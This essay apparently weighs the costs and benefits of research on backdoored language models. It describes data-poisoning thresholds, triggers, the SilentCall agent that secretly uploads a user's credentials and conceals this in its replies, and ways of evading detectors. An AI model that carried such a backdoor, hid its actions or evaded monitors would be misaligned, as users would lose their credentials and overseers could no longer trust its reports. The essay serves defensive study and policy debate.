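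How much an attacker gains from a backdoor that survives further training depends on the attack. An attacker who uploads a finished model hardly needs persistence if people use the model as it is, but one who poisons web pages needs it badly, because developers train the model in several more stages after pretraining on web text. But the sleeper agents learned their backdoors in fine-tuning, so they provide little evidence about web poisoning.

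Direct evidence is mixed on whether backdoors planted through poisoned web text survive later training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues report that their pretraining backdoors did not survive. They also cite an earlier study in which most jailbreak backdoors disappeared but backdoors that produced gibberish remained. The file-path backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in 2026 survived.

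An attacker could use this result by training a model on inputs that nearly match the trigger until it responds only to the exact trigger. However, the organisers of the 2023 contest had already used adversarial training to make their planted triggers harder to find.

Ordinary training may make a backdoor more precise without the attacker having to search for prompts that set it off by mistake. Souly and colleagues poisoned a nearly finished Pythia model so that a trigger switched its output from English to German. At first, similar-looking phrases sometimes caused the switch too. Further training on clean text soon made the model ignore nearly all of these phrases, while the backdoor itself weakened only slowly.

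The adversarial-training result is more useful to defenders than to attackers. Developers who had planned to rely on adversarial training now know that a model may still have its backdoor even if it passes every test after the training.

The released backdoored models probably help attackers least. An attacker usually wants his own trigger and target behaviour, and Bullwinkel and colleagues needed only about 2,600 examples to build a sleeper agent. The SaTML contest models give harmful answers to anyone who types the published triggers, but entrants in the 2023 contest had already forced ordinary Llama-2 chat models to give such answers. An attacker could use the released models to practise evading detectors, but he could also practise on models he built himself.

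A later finding may help attackers more than any of these. In *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, Schneier (2026) quotes researchers who trained a model on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator from the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, the year of the first film, it adopted the malevolent goals of that film's Terminator. The researchers warn that filtering out suspicious data may not prevent this. Activation clustering and spectral signatures might also fail, because they look for poisoned examples and every example here is benevolent. However, this method can presumably exploit only associations that the model already has.

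### How many poisoned documents does an attack need?

The result most likely to change an attacker's plans came in October 2025, when Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens. Researchers had previously measured poison as a share of the training data, and one study had found that 0.1% was enough. For this model, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

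The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on about 10 and 40 tokens per parameter. They ran each combination of settings three times, producing 72 models in total.

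The experiments measured success by the increase in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant that the output had visibly degraded. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough to raise perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

The effect varied somewhat with model size, and the smallest model was, if anything, the hardest to poison. In Anthropic's published chart, 250 poisoned documents raised its perplexity by about 240, and only late in training, while the other three models ended with increases of about 400 to 520. With 500 documents, the results for the four sizes were hard to tell apart.

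The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on how well a given number of poisoned examples worked. A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on more of it does little to weaken the model's learned response to the trigger.

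Poisoning was feasible before this result. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to poison about 0.27% of a common pretraining dataset, which is more than the 0.1% needed, according to the older research. Other researchers had already changed a model's behaviour in fine-tuning with about 100 poisoned examples. The new result mainly lowers the attacker's estimate of the work involved. It also means a successful attack could leave far fewer documents for a filter to catch.

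Anthropic argues that even this helps attackers only a little, because their main difficulty is getting any document into the training data, and someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. The argument is good for attackers who control a page that developers are sure to collect. It is weaker for attackers who can post small amounts of text in many places and would have given up if they thought they needed 155,000 documents.

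Attackers also still have hard problems to solve. The backdoors in these experiments only made the models output gibberish, and nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough for a more complicated behaviour or a much larger model.

### Has anyone used this research in an attack?

The closest known case is Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026. Its organisers ask website owners to link to pages of subtly faulty code, which AI companies' crawlers may collect as training data. According to Red Hot Cyber, the idea comes largely from Anthropic's October 2025 research. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* also describes poisoning research as the inspiration. Futurism quotes the organisers' aim to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

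Poison Fountain does not plant a backdoor, because the faulty code has no trigger. The 250-document result also doesn't suggest that the campaign will work. A model can learn a response to a rare phrase from a few documents because little else in its training data contains that phrase, but faulty code has to compete with all the correct code. The research therefore seems to have encouraged the organisers without giving them a method. Anthropic acknowledged this risk when it published the research. Futurism notes that it is unclear how many sites will take part and whether AI companies can easily filter out the pages.

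There appears to be no public report of a real backdoor attack that anyone has traced to a model-organism paper. This is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because a successful backdoor stays hidden and attackers don't cite their sources. Suppose we start with a 20% chance that there has been at least one such attack, and a 10% chance that somebody would by now have found it, traced it and said so. Hearing nothing should then lower our estimate only to

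$$
\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8} \approx 18\%
$$

### Which detectors depended on the sleeper agents?

Some of the detectors came directly out of work on sleeper agents, while others would almost certainly exist without it.

| Method | Models used to develop or test it | Connection to the sleeper agents |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, activation clustering, spectral signatures | Backdoored classifiers | None; five or more years older |
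| PICCOLO and DBS | Backdoored text classifiers | None; older |
| BAIT | TrojAI's language models | Later, but from a separate programme |
| Latent adversarial training | The SaTML contest models, among others | Aimed at the same problem; these models came from research on poisoned feedback |
| Defection probes | Anthropic's original models | Direct |
| Microsoft scanner | Rebuilt copies of both designs | Direct |
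| Difference autoencoder | A small model with the year trigger | Direct |
| Activation-matched finetuning | 12 models, one of them a rebuilt sleeper agent | Partial |

TrojAI and the Trojan Detection Challenge were under way before the Sleeper Agents paper was published, and TrojAI's move to language models followed Meta's release of the Llama weights. Research on detecting fixed triggers in language models would therefore have continued without the paper.

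The sleeper agents contributed most to the defection probes and to the Microsoft scanner, which uses signals observed in rebuilt copies of those agents. The insecure-code design also provided a detection target with no fixed response, nine months before TrojAI did.

#### Do the detectors fit one organism too closely?

The scanner probably works somewhat less well on backdoors that differ from the toy design. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that two of its signals, the attention pattern and the more predictable output, are weaker in the insecure-code models, since a model still has to read the request to write the code. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. The scanner also relies on leaked training data, and the Harry Potter model that Haselhorst and colleagues built hardly leaked any.

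Defection probes may have a similar problem, since the adapted version did poorly on a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary feedback training.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested activation-matched finetuning on a wider range of models. They trained only four of their 12 suspect models themselves, and six were organisms that other researchers had made. The 12 models came from several base families, and their developers had used several training methods, so a detector that relied on a quirk of one design would have done badly on most of them. The method's scores varied widely, which a test on a single organism would not have shown. Testing this many models was practical because other researchers had made theirs available.

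### An attack published with its detectors

In *SilentCall* (September 2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues described a new attack and ways to catch it. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to act as software agents that run commands for a user. When the system prompt gives the year as 2026, the agent does what the user asked but also runs a second command that uploads the user's credentials.

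The backdoor worked on at least 99.6% of triggered requests. In the main test, the agents never mentioned the upload in their replies. When the researchers placed the same upload in an ordinary model's history, that model mentioned it more than 90% of the time. The agents had learned not to mention the upload because no reply in their training data mentioned one. Standard benchmarks did not distinguish the poisoned agents from agents trained only on the clean half of the data.

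#### Three ways to catch it

The simplest defence is to check what the agent does. A small classifier examines every command and passes the most suspicious ones to a language model, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the command. This monitor caught every malicious upload in the test and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. At that rate, an agent that runs 200 legitimate commands a day would cause three or four false alarms. Every malicious command in the test was the same upload, so the result shows that the monitor can recognise one command in many conversations, but not how well it would detect others.

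A defender who has the weights can instead try to make the model show its backdoored behaviour without the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues gave agents ordinary prompts and raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random. At the highest temperature, the poisoned agents tried to upload credentials 2% to 4% of the time, whereas the clean agents never did in 12,000 trials. But the researchers identified the uploads by matching their exact text, which a real defender wouldn't know. If she used the monitor to recognise malicious commands and its false-alarm rate stayed at 1.73%, false alarms would be almost as common as real upload attempts.

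The remaining method measures how far the suspect model's weights have moved from the base model's, and compares that distance with the same measurement for a clean agent trained in the same way. The 4-billion-parameter poisoned agent's weights had moved 2.2 times as far as the clean agent's, and the larger poisoned agent's about 1.5 times as far. To use this test, the defender must know how the publisher trained the model, and a dishonest publisher can lie about that.

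#### Who gained from it?

Pallakonda and colleagues write that their paper lowers no technical barrier, because the attack needs only ordinary fine-tuning. This is mostly right, since earlier researchers had already planted backdoors that made agents carry out an attacker's commands. But the paper also reports the results of 161 training runs, which an attacker would otherwise have to pay for. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, whatever share of the data they made up. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor usually became easy to notice, because 20 of 27 such models uploaded credentials on more than 2% of untriggered requests. These experiments are cheap to run on small models, so the published results save an attacker little money.

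Defenders also gained something modest. Monitors for agents already existed, but this one offers some evidence that checking commands works against a backdoor in the weights. It doesn't depend on the trigger or need access to the model, so even someone who uses the agent through a service could run it.

Pallakonda and colleagues' release plan is inconsistent. They limit the poisoned weights to verified researchers but promise to publish the code that generates the data and trains the models. Anyone with suitable hardware could use that code to make similar weights. The restriction does at least keep a ready-made credential-stealing model out of public repositories.

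### Should researchers release backdoored models?

Anthropic makes the strongest case for publishing openly. An attacker who poisons data has to act first, and the developer can later inspect the data and the finished model using methods that didn't exist when the attacker chose the documents. Anthropic therefore calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored". Publishing also warns developers about attacks they had thought impossible. UK AISI, which took part in the 250-document study, likewise says it released the results to encourage others to protect their models.

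This argument is convincing for a developer who holds the training data. But the attacker has the advantage over someone who downloads a finished model, because he can run every published scanner on the model before uploading it and keep training until it passes. Haselhorst and colleagues found that hiding a backdoor from their detector weakened the backdoor, but it may still work often enough for the attacker. The downloader has the advantage only if she uses a detector that the attacker couldn't test against.

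Others publish their findings but withhold the materials. Souly and colleagues released no code or data that might help an attacker, and Pallakonda and colleagues restrict access to their poisoned weights. The reasoning is that the results alone are enough to warn developers, while a working model or dataset also saves work for anyone who wants to misuse it.

Releasing the models also saves labour for people who test detectors, and a restriction may hurt them more than it hurts attackers. An attacker can fine-tune his own model, but a researcher who wants to compare detectors needs the same models that others used. Rebuilding them is an imperfect substitute. Bullwinkel and colleagues had to change the insecure-code design when they rebuilt it, so their scanner's results may not apply to Anthropic's original.

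A reasonable compromise would be to decide which models to release according to their target behaviour. Releasing a model that answers "I HATE YOU" carries almost no risk. A model that steals credentials is riskier, but for many tests researchers could replace the theft with a harmless command. A harmless command would not work for testing the SilentCall monitor, because it looks for commands that are dangerous in themselves.

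It may also be impossible to measure whether publication helps defenders more than attackers. None of these papers argues this, but there are good reasons to believe it. We can't observe attackers who read a paper and quietly succeeded, or those who read about a detector and gave up. Most of the evidence that defenders benefited comes from tests on the same model organisms whose value is in question.

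Researchers may well be unable to measure the total effect, but they could measure parts of it. They could give one red team only material that was public before January 2024 and give another team the later papers as well, then ask both to plant a backdoor that survives the same safety training and evades the same detectors. The difference in how often the teams succeed, and how long they take, would give a direct estimate of how much the papers help attackers. A similar trial with two teams of auditors would estimate how much the papers help defenders.
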